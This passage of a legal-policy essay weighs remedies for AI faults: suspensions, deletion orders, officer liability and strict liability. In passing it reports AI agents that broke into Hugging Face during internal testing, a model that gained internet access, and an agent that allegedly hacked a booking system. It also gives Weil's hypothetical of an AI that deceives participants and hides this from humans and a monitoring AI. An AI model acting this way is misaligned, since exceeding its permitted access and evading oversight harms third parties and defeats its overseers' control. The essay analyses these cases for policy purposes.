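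The Commission can also act faster under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lets it order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the law. A developer would probably challenge such an order in court, because the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions on evaluating models and on the procedure for fines.

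Even a successful withdrawal would not remove every copy from use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so taking OpenAI's products off the European market would not have stopped them. A developer also cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Orders to delete a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has made several companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to delete models built on data collected from children without their parents' permission, and paid $1.5 million.

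In both cases the violation lay in the data, so deletion removed what the company had gained from it. Deletion is less suited to a fault in a system's behaviour. Unlike a suspension, which costs more the longer the repair takes, deletion costs the same however quickly the developer responds. If a model cost $100 million to train and the fault would cost $1 million to repair, deletion destroys up to $100 million of value to end it. The developer might then train a replacement by the same methods and reproduce the fault.

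Deletion also destroys evidence, since investigators may need to rerun the faulty version to find out how often it broke the law. A court that wants a model out of use should order the developer to shut it down everywhere and deposit a sealed copy with the regulator.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is a better precedent for policy-level violations. Rite Aid's face-recognition system repeatedly matched innocent customers to photos of suspected shoplifters, and employees followed them, searched them or called the police. In a 2023 settlement, the company agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years and to delete the photos it had collected and the models built from them. The ban covered one function and left the pharmacies open, so customers lost very little. But a fixed five-year term gives a company no reason to fix the problem sooner. The order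 also came more than three years after Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, too late to protect the people it had misidentified.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

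The pause shows that a large developer can interrupt its most valuable research for more than a week and survive. Customers could keep using the models already on sale, so the pause also avoided the main objection to suspending a product. Regulators might therefore find it easier to suspend training or internal testing than to withdraw a popular model. After the Hugging Face break-in, training and internal testing may also be where regulators most need the power to order a suspension.

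OpenAI decided for itself when the repair was good enough. A company that pauses voluntarily loses ground to its rivals every day, so it has a reason to restart early, especially when competition is intense. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, which evidently did not prevent September's incident. A law could let developers pause whenever they like but require an outside evaluator to confirm the repair before they restart. The evaluator would need a deadline of a few days, because developers would avoid pausing if every pause led to a two-month review.

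## Personal liability for officers

Fines and suspensions take money from a company, and therefore from its shareholders, but the manager who skipped a test or restarted a system too early may lose nothing. Officer liability can expose that manager to a personal fine, a ban from the industry or a prison sentence. However, a company that already pays for all the harm it causes has good reason to discipline its own managers, so it is not obvious why the state should punish them too.

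### What an employer can take away

The usual argument for personal liability is that employers can't punish employees hard enough. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, imagine an employee who might cause an accident that does $500,000 of harm. The chance is 4% if he is careless and 1% if he is careful, and being careful takes effort he values at $2,000. Care prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. The company has to pay the $500,000, so it wants him to be careful, but it can't observe whether he is. The most it can do after an accident is withhold his year's pay of about $32,000. Care cuts his chance of losing that pay by three percentage points, which is worth less than $1,000 to him, so he isn't careful.

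In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an employee would take care if an accident cost him at least $66,667. If the employer can't impose that much, the state can make up the difference, because someone who faces jail for not paying a fine will borrow from relatives to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell use a fine of $100,000, though on their figures $34,000 would be enough. The employee demands higher wages for the risk of being fined, but the company's cost per unit of output, including liability, still falls from $50,000 to $38,000, or to $37,000 if the law deducts the employee's fine from what the company owes. Raising the company's own fine above the harm would generally achieve nothing, since the company already wants careful employees and has no stronger way to get them.

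Software widens the gap between the harm one person can cause and the amount that person can pay. A careless release manager puts a fault into every car, whereas a careless bus driver crashes one bus. The 10,000 illegal school-bus passes in the earlier example did $500,000 of harm. A fleet five times as large would do $2.5 million of harm, but the manager's savings would be the same.

Managers may also leave before a fault comes to light. If half of them have left by then, and the company can punish only current staff, the expected loss from a $32,000 penalty falls to $16,000. A public authority can still fine a manager who has changed jobs. Companies can partly solve this problem by deferring or reclaiming bonuses, and some reclaim large sums, but a company has little reason to do so if it expects to escape punishment itself.

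Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as a possible second-best sanction when a person's assets are too small for a fine to be fully effective. It is second best because society pays for the prison and loses the prisoner's work.

Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence but keep the company strictly liable. If neither the court nor the employer punishes a careful employee, taking care cuts his risk of punishment from 4% to zero instead of to 1%. The smallest fine that makes him take care then drops from $34,000 to $18,000. The company must still pay for every accident, so that its prices reflect the harm that remains.

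### When the company pays the fine for its managers

A personal fine does little to deter an officer if the company or its insurer pays it. Polinsky and Shavell would still allow insurance and indemnity (a company's promise to pay its employees' penalties), as long as the employee and the company together pay for the full harm. The company then loses money if its promise makes employees careless, so it will be cautious about making one.

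That argument fails when the company usually escapes liability. Suppose the authorities discover only one accident in ten, and the law doesn't raise the fine to compensate. A careless employee then costs the company $2,000 in expected liability and a careful one $500. The company won't pay $2,000 more in wages to save $1,500, so it prefers carelessness and will promise to cover any personal fine. A ban on indemnity is therefore most useful for violations that are hard to detect.

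### Four ways to make an officer answer

Legislators have to decide what an officer must have known to be liable. American food and drug law doesn't require any knowledge. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's general manager for shipments in which he had taken no personal part. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it reinstated the conviction of the head of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, where inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Slabe explains that under these cases an officer can be liable without committing the violation or knowing about it, but can escape liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

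*Park* is a useful precedent for repeated violations. John Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. Prosecutors answered that inspectors had already warned him about rats in another warehouse, in Philadelphia, so he had reason to doubt that the delegation was working. Park was fined a total of $250. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties. But two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, were each sentenced to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors did not claim they knew the eggs were contaminated.

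The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify its accounts. Officers are criminally liable for certifying a false report only if they knew it was false, and they face up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification was wilful. They must also certify that they have recently evaluated the company's internal controls, which makes it harder to claim ignorance. Even so, in 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under the act, although all five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

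In Britain, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. Firms record which senior manager is responsible for what. If a firm breaks the rules, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. This standard is close to negligence, and the regulator doesn't have to prove intent.

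The fourth law, the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, was written for self-driving cars. A company commits an offence if it gives the government information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety. Section 20 makes it an offence to ignore an official demand for information or to answer it falsely. Under section 26, the individual whom the company has nominated for that information also commits the company's offence, and prosecutors don't have to prove that this person knew of the falsehood. Other sections cover senior managers and create an aggravated offence where somebody dies or is seriously injured. TaxiPoint reports that a minister has described the result as a "duty of candour" for firms and their senior managers. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will apply it.

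Cruise paid $500,000 for giving NHTSA a false report about a crash in which one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a named person at the company would also have faced a criminal charge.

### Wells Fargo's executives

The fake accounts at Wells Fargo led to one of the longest recent efforts to punish a company's managers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought actions against eleven former executives. Those who settled early paid the most:

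| Former executive | Post | Penalty first ordered | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of retail banking | Settled | More than $21 million, including one from the securities regulator |
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | Settled | $17.5 million |
| James Strother | General counsel | Settled | $3.5 million |
| Michael Loughlin | Chief risk officer | Settled | $1.25 million |
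| David Julian | Chief auditor | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko | Executive audit director | $1.5 million | $50,000 |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Risk officer for retail banking | $10 million | Nothing |

Stumpf and Tolstedt also received lifetime bans from banking, according to Banking Dive. In January 2025, the OCC (2025) ordered the three penalties that were later reduced the most. In April, it settled with the two auditors while their appeal was pending. In October, it dropped both the fine and the industry ban against Russ Anderson (Law360, *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC*, 2025).

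American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* estimates that defending the last three cases cost tens of millions of dollars, and possibly more than $100 million. The bank's insurance paid the lawyers, and the OCC ended up with $150,000. The retired judge who had heard the cases guessed that the agency no longer expected support from the appeals courts.

The OCC collected more than $43 million from the executives, about 1.4% of the bank's own $3 billion settlement. Personal fines therefore fall far short of covering harm on this scale, though they can still be a heavy loss for an executive. American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal* reports that Tolstedt had earned more than $100 million at the bank, which reclaimed about $65 million of it. Including her fines, she lost around $86 million.

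She was also the only executive whom prosecutors charged. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, a charge that did not concern the accounts themselves. A 2015 memo that she knew would reach the OCC did not mention that 1,000 to 1,200 employees a year were losing their jobs or resigning during investigations into sales misconduct. The maximum sentence was five years. Prosecutors asked for 12 months, arguing that such misconduct rarely comes to light, and the judge gave her three years of probation, including six months of home confinement.

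The prosecutors' argument applied the deterrence multiplier to a person, and the judge resisted it. She said it would be unacceptable to make one defendant "bear the weight of this entire scandal", and that punishing more of the culpable people would deter better. A multiplier works reasonably well for companies because their fines average out over many violations, but it works badly for people because the one manager who happens to be caught is also punished for those who weren't.

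Companies can also scapegoat junior employees. Wells Fargo fired 5,300 employees for sales misconduct over five years, many of whom had been under pressure to meet sales targets, before any senior executive lost a job over the scandal. An AI developer could similarly dismiss the engineer whose code change exposed a fault without disciplining the manager who had cut the testing budget.

The three executives who fought longest were all in risk or audit, the jobs meant to catch misconduct. It makes sense to hold such people responsible if they hide what they find. But anyone considering a job as an AI developer's head of safety will notice that Russ Anderson spent nine years under investigation or in litigation, and feared bankruptcy, before the OCC settled for nothing. If a safety chief has a 2% chance each year of a mistaken $1 million fine, she needs $20,000 a year in extra pay to break even,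 and more if she dislikes risk. Money may not persuade her to accept a similar chance of prison. The developers with the worst records would probably have the most trouble hiring a safety chief.

### Ten years of the British regime

The British regime has produced very few penalties, although it covered almost 50,000 firms by the end of 2019. Between the start of 2022 and late 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) closed 30 investigations of senior managers for possible breaches of the regime, excluding two in which it dropped that part of the case. Of the 30, two ended in a fine or public censure, 28 in no formal action and none in a ban, according to the FCA's *Reference Case Number: FOI11771*. HSF Kramer (2024) noted that the FCA's chief executive wanted only a third of cases to end without action, but the actual share was 93%. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior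 management* counted 68 investigations since 2017 and two final penalties.

One of the few cases resembles a bad AI release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the supplier running the platform was ready. Nobody had intended the failure, and fining him did not require proof of intent. In another case, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank paid £118,808. JD Supra described that case as only the third successful action against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules.

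A low number of penalties could mean either that managers have become careful or that they don't take the threat seriously. When the Bank of England's supervisory arm evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of firms said it had improved individual behaviour, though they may have been reluctant to criticise it to their own regulator.

There is little evidence on how companies respond to personal liability for officers. In the best-known study, published in 2008, Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American companies inflated their profits less through accounting adjustments and more by changing real operations, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Such changes are harder to challenge. Congress tightened auditing at the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of making executives personally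 certify the accounts. If certification was partly responsible, managers at AI companies who are personally liable for one measured violation may likewise shift the risk to something that nobody measures.

In April 2026 the British government said it wanted to halve the regime's administrative burden (*Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, 2026). It plans to let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval first, and to remove the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities from statute. A bill to do this entered Parliament in May (Simmons & Simmons, *SMCR+ View*, 2026). Lawyers have warned that notification could let unsuitable people through (Law360, *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*). The FCA, however, wants to impose larger fines on individuals, after tribunals forced it to reduce several, including the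 one imposed on Jes Staley, the former Barclays chief executive (Umesh, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*, 2026).

Removing paperwork needn't weaken deterrence. But regulators would be unwise to let the statement of responsibilities lapse when they write the replacement rules, because they use it to identify whom to pursue.

### Whose name to put on a fault that nobody chose

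Courts have convicted Volkswagen managers over software that engineers wrote to cheat emissions tests. When an AI system learns a fault in training, there may be no comparable decision to punish. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) describes a "many hands" problem, in which different people and companies select the data, train the model, adapt it and connect it to other software, so each can blame another after a violation. The British car law partly avoids this problem by making the company choose a person beforehand, but legislators still have to decide what that person is responsible for.

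Approving a release is the obvious act to hold officers personally liable for, and the riskiest. Suppose a manager approves 50 releases a year, and one in 50 contains a serious fault that no reasonable test would have caught. Under a rule like the one in *Park*, she commits about one offence a year however careful she is, unless a court accepts that she was powerless to prevent it. She will protect herself by delaying releases, including some repairs. If the school-bus fault does $5,000 of harm a day, as in the earlier example, delaying its repair by 30 days for extra testing costs the public $150,000.

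Negligence is fairer, but it requires some agreement on which tests a careful manager would run. British financial regulators already face this difficulty. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examined AI in retail finance for the FCA. According to Simmons & Simmons's summary, managers may struggle to show they took reasonable steps when an AI system acts by itself within set limits and people only monitor it. Lawyers at CMS also regard the question as open. Until regulators answer it, an approver should be personally liable only for skipping tests that the law or the company's own published framework required.

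Certifying a repair is a better basis for liability, because by then the company knows what the fault is and can test for it. The certificate could state which version contains the repair, how many vehicles have it and how the repaired system performed, for instance that it encountered 3,000 stopped school buses without passing any. Waymo assured Austin's school district on 5 November 2025 that updates were in place, but it didn't finish installing them across the fleet until 12 days later. With a certificate that included a vehicle count, the district would have known that some vehicles still lacked the updates.

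An officer who signs a repair certificate should be guilty if she knows it is false or hasn't checked whether it is true. She should not be guilty just because an honestly tested repair fails, since the company can pay for that. If she were, nobody would sign, and a good repair might wait for weeks. To stop companies from avoiding the risk by never certifying anything, the law could forbid a company to operate its system in the affected situation after the repair period unless somebody has signed.

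**Signing the safety report** has the best record in practice. Tolstedt was convicted and Cruise settled because they left facts out of information for a regulator, and those omissions were much easier to prove than who was to blame for the underlying conduct. A signer who never reads the logs has nothing to report, which is also a problem with reporting deadlines. The report should therefore describe how the company searched its logs as well as what it found, including how many tasks it sampled and when. Investigators can check that description against the company's records to catch a signer who invents a search.

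Whoever signs must have the power to take the cars off the road or switch off the agents without asking anybody's permission. In most companies that means the chief executive or somebody who reports directly to the chief executive. If a developer can nominate a junior compliance officer, it will nominate a scapegoat, and the officer will have a good defence under *Park* because they lacked the power to prevent the violation.

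### What AI laws require now

The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois impose fines on the developer. The EU's AI Act comes closer to naming a person, because it requires the maker of a high-risk system to declare in writing that the system meets the act's requirements and to give the name and function of whoever signs the declaration. But the act sets no separate penalty for the signer and allows people to sign on the company's behalf, so the signature is mostly useful for identifying a possible witness.

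China punishes individuals. Its 2023 rules on generative AI refer violations to older laws, including the Personal Information Protection Law. Under that law, the people directly responsible for a serious breach can face a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) and a temporary ban on serving as senior managers. Officials identify these people after the violation, so managers have less warning that they will be held responsible than they would under the British car law.

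American car law can also hold individuals liable, but only for deliberate lies. Anyone who misleads NHTSA to hide a defect that has killed or seriously injured people faces up to 15 years in prison. Nobody was hurt in the illegal passes of buses that Waymo traced to the August fault, so this provision would not cover a false report about them.

California could fill part of the gap without creating a new kind of offence. The legislature could require a named officer to sign the developer's statements about catastrophic risk. If the officer knew a statement was false, she would have to pay part of the fine, and the company could not reimburse her.

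## Strict liability for the harm done

Fines, suspensions and officer penalties all require an official to act, but a victim can sue directly. Under strict liability, the victim must prove that the system caused the harm but, unlike in a negligence case, does not also have to prove that the developer was careless.

### Careful companies that do too much

Strict liability and negligence can each make a company careful, but they differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage, as Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). The numbers here come from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), with dollar signs added.

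Suppose that each time a company carries out some activity, it risks an accident that costs a stranger $100. Without precautions the chance of an accident is 15%. Precautions costing $3 lower it to 10%, and precautions costing $6 lower it to 8%. The $3 precautions are the best choice, because they prevent $5 of expected harm, while spending another $3 would prevent only $2 more. Under strict liability the company pays for both precautions and harm, so its expected total is $15 with no precautions, $13 with the $3 ones and $14 with the $6 ones. Under negligence it pays $15 on average if it does nothing and $3 if it takes the precautions the court expects, so it chooses the $3 precautions under either rule.

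The company also decides how often to do the activity, and here the rules diverge:

| Times done | Benefit to the company | Cost of precautions | Expected harm to strangers | Company's gain under negligence | Company's gain under strict liability (also society's gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $3 | $10 | $37 | $27 |
| 2 | $60 | $6 | $20 | $54 | **$34** |
| 3 | $69 | $9 | $30 | **$60** | $30 |
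| 4 | $71 | $12 | $40 | $59 | $19 |

Under a negligence rule, the company carries out the activity a third time because doing so brings in $9 and requires only $3 of precautions. The third time also exposes strangers to another $10 of expected harm, which leaves society $4 worse off. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for that harm, so it stops after the second time.

The difference grows with scale. Suppose an AI assistant gives a billion answers a year, and its developer has run every test a court could ask for. One answer in ten million still causes someone other than the user a $100,000 loss, so the expected harm is one cent per answer, or $10 million a year. Each answer costs half a cent to produce, and 400 million of them, such as automatic summaries that few people read, are worth only one cent each to anybody. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for the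 accidents, so it gains up to half a cent on each of these low-value answers while strangers lose an average of one cent. Society loses $2 million a year on them. Under strict liability, each answer costs the developer 1.5 cents, so it stops producing the 400 million low-value answers, and the yearly harm falls to $6 million.

How much care is enough also depends on scale. A $1 million test that prevents a fifth of the accidents is worth running if the system gives a billion answers, because it avoids $2 million in harm, but not if the system gives 100 million, because it then avoids only $200,000. A court applying negligence would have to raise its standard as use of the system grew. Under strict liability, the developer has its own reason to do this calculation.

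In principle, a court could find a company negligent for doing too much of an activity. Shavell doubts that courts can competently decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. An AI developer's logs would at least show how often people used the system, but not how much each use was worth. Shavell adds that a company will neglect anything else that courts leave out of their standard of care, such as research into safer technology.

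The argument for strict liability is strongest when the victims are strangers. Customers who understand a risk will use a product less because they bear the harm themselves. If they underestimate the risk, they will use the product too much under a negligence rule. Strict liability corrects this by adding the cost of the harm to the price. People who trust a chatbot too much underestimate its risk in this way.

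### Breaches that hurt nobody

Neither rule applies to a breach that hurts nobody. In an example from *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but can't be sued.

The robotaxi fleet that illegally passes 10,000 stopped school buses would therefore probably pay nothing. Its expected liability still equals the expected harm, so a rational company that could afford the damages would fix the fault.

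Under strict liability, the company learns little before the first accident. At 100 illegal passes per school day, the average wait for that accident is 1,000 school days, or more than five school years. Managers who have gone years without a claim may conclude that the fault is harmless. A fine for each pass would reach the company in the first week.

Small harms are a different problem, since they do occur but victims rarely claim for them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a user in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else, who could hardly justify hiring a lawyer over the lost place. The billing agent that overcharges 10,000 customers by $50 each does $500,000 of harm. If 3% of them notice and get their money back, the company pays only $15,000, so it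 would not spend $100,000 on a repair.

A class action can combine small claims, but many companies' terms require customers to bring disputes one at a time before a private arbitrator. Courts also often dismiss claims for purely financial losses, as Choi notes. Some victims never learn that they have a claim. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses AI to steal a bank login and whose victim doesn't know that AI was involved. A public fine suits these violations better than damages, because an agency can act on the logs without waiting for 10,000 customers to complain.

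### Weil's charge for near misses

At the other extreme, some harms are too large for any company to pay for. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has argued that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous activity", the category under which American courts already impose strict liability for blasting. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) also proposes punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Since nobody could collect damages after a true catastrophe, Weil would make developers pay for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it.

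He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants, and hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

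The $2 billion is the right amount only if such a revealing accident is sure to happen and reach a court. If the chance is one in four, the developer expects to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $8 billion. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if warning accidents are unlikely. The developer could also be overcharged when many copies share a policy. If the same version ran trials at five hospitals and participants sued over all five, five juries could each charge the developer $2 billion. The $10 billion total would be correct if every trial carried its own 0.2% risk, but five times too much if the 0.2% was the risk of releasing the version at all.

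American law also makes such an award difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in this example they are 200 times the compensation, far above the single-digit ratio that the Supreme Court usually allows. State courts or legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, as Weil suggests, but they can't change the limit on the ratio, because it comes from the Constitution.

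The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If it settled on 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators need the same estimate and must make it before any system has failed. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator deciding whether to require a $1 million test can act on a very rough estimate, whereas any error in the jury's estimate changes the award in proportion.

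Even if courts accepted the whole proposal, it would not cover harmless breaches, because its punitive damages depend on an injured person suing. A system could break into 1,000 computers and reveal an enormous risk, but if it damaged nothing, there would be no case for a jury.

### Whether courts would go along

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would instead have to show negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies to test better, as it has in computer security.

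The existing tests for an abnormally dangerous activity support his prediction. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably qualify because only a few companies do it, although courts are reluctant to add to the list. But an activity can count as common even if only one company does it. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, explains that a town's only gas supplier may escape strict liability because its pipes run everywhere, and a widely used chatbot looks more like that gas supply than like blasting.

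Shavell regards the requirement that an activity be uncommon as a mistake. He argues that if strict liability would usefully restrain one person doing something dangerous, it should also restrain a thousand people doing the same thing. He found no other country with such a rule, and traced the American rule to the advisers who drafted an influential 1938 summary of the country's accident law. His argument is persuasive, but courts have followed the rule for decades, and AI developers would invoke it.

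Courts also usually refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable on this ground once a dangerous object has left its control. A developer whose model people download could use that defence. The defence is less convincing when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change it or switch it off at any time.

A useful activity can normally cover the cost of the harm it does and continue, so the social value of AI is a weaker reason to reject strict liability than Calo's prediction might suggest. The exception is an activity that benefits people who don't pay for it, like the robotaxi fleet that crashes less than human drivers. Weil would reward such benefits separately, through grants, prizes or tax credits.

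Choi prefers negligence because, under it, courts examine the people who designed, tested and maintained a system. He would consider judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by the established practice of their profession, since the field has not agreed on what is reasonable. His main argument against strict liability is that it merely penalizes developers if they don't know how to prevent harm at a sensible cost. The usual case for strict liability assumes that developers know best how to prevent harm and will use that knowledge if they must pay for the harm.

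Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. Negligence requires only well-established precautions, so it gives a developer little reason to discover new ones. A developer that pays for all its accidents has a reason to fund research into new precautions. Weil seems right about undiscovered faults, at least where research can make progress. Once the developer has found a fault, negligence is often enough, because continuing to run a system with a known fault is hard to defend as reasonable care.

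The choice between the two rules also matters less for policy-level violations, because courts often treat the breach of a safety law as strong or conclusive proof of negligence. If a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus and hits a child, the child's family will have little trouble proving negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer fault without access to the underlying data. Strict liability makes the most difference when a system injures people without breaking a clear rule.

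Under both rules the victim must still prove causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the connection between the two is not too remote. If a third party has retrained the model and changed its behaviour, the original developer can reasonably argue that it could not foresee the result. Choi considers the argument that the AI itself broke the chain of causation much weaker, because the developer released an unpredictable system without proper controls.

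A shared policy can make the first part easier to prove. Investigators can feed the recorded inputs from an accident to both the faulty and the repaired version. If the faulty version drives on in 95 of 100 reruns and the repaired one in two, the fault very probably caused the accident. Nobody can rerun a human driver in this way. The method works less well for conversations, because a different early answer would have changed what the user wrote afterwards.

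### The law in Europe and America

The EU's new product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and a maker must pay for harm from a defect even if it was careful. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a company.

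Two rules in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive suit policy-level violations. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product defective if the company refuses. A maker can also be liable for defects that appear after the sale if it still controls the product, for example through software updates. In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the EU's highest court ruled that if a series of devices has a potential defect, a court may treat every device in the series as defective. If the same reasoning applies to software, proof of a fault in one copy could allow a court to treat every copy as defective.

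But the directive still requires the victim to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer of the billion-answer assistant might owe nothing for its 100 accidents a year if a court found that the assistant met this standard. The directive also covers only death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, so a customer whom a billing agent overcharged gets nothing under it. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not use it to claim for the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

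A second proposal, the AI liability directive, would have helped victims who sue for negligence by allowing courts to presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, think the withdrawal has left the European rules partly ambiguous. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program must rely on national law and on rules against discrimination.

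Courts in the United States are still deciding whether software is a product. They have usually held that it is not, unless it comes inside a physical object. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself proceed with product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed that reasoning.

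In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. They claimed strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said he had misused it. A year later, Axios counted a dozen suits against the company alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. If many families can show that the same version of ChatGPT responded to similar distress in the same harmful way, they will have good evidence of a defect, though each must still prove what caused their own loss.

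The largest verdict so far came in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 a federal jury found the design defective and the warnings inadequate. It set compensation at $129 million and Tesla's share of the blame at 33%, so Tesla owed about $43 million of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

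Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have paid only a third of the loss, although it alone could change the software. The case also depended heavily on evidence that Tesla held. Tesla had said it could not find the crash data, but the plaintiffs' expert recovered it from the car's computer. Victims with smaller losses could not have paid for that work and would probably have lost.

### What happened to toxic spills

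American environmental law offers a rare chance to compare strict liability with negligence. In the 1980s and 1990s, most states passed laws that made polluters pay for cleaning up toxic sites, some under strict liability and others under negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) used reports to the EPA to compare injuries from chemical spills across states over nine years, allowing for differences in industry, population density, hazardous waste and enforcement. In the simplest comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states with negligence rules. After allowing for fixed differences between states, the strict liability states still had about 40% more.

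The likely reason is that serious spills led states to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin therefore first estimated how likely each state was to adopt it, given its past spills, economy and politics, and used that prediction in place of the actual law. The result reversed, and strict liability now appeared to cut injuries roughly in half. Among the states that had it, however, injuries fell by only about 10% over five years.

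This estimate deserves caution because it moves from twice the injuries to half of them when the method changes. The second method assumes that the factors predicting adoption have no other connection with later injuries, but one of those factors, past spills, could easily have one. The federal clean-up law also imposed strict liability at the worst sites already, so the study measured only what the state laws added. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) found that the results depended on the chemical, with no detectable effect for one family of solvents. The final version, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002), concluded that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe. On balance the evidence favours strict liability, but it is not strong enough to predict the effect in another industry.

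The 1999 study's finding about company size may matter more for AI. In strict-liability states, having 1% more small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large plants made no difference. In negligence states, the large plants were associated with injuries. One explanation is that large companies handed their riskiest work to small ones, which could not pay much if they caused harm. However, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Austin and Alberini, 2001) found that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so existing small firms may have taken on riskier work. An AI developer might similarly leave the riskiest uses of its model to small companies that build products on it if the law made only those companies liable.

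### The developer or the operator

A hospital that uses another company's diagnostic model is an operator, and either the hospital or the developer could have prevented a mistake. The developer could have made the model more accurate, and the hospital's doctor could have checked its answer.

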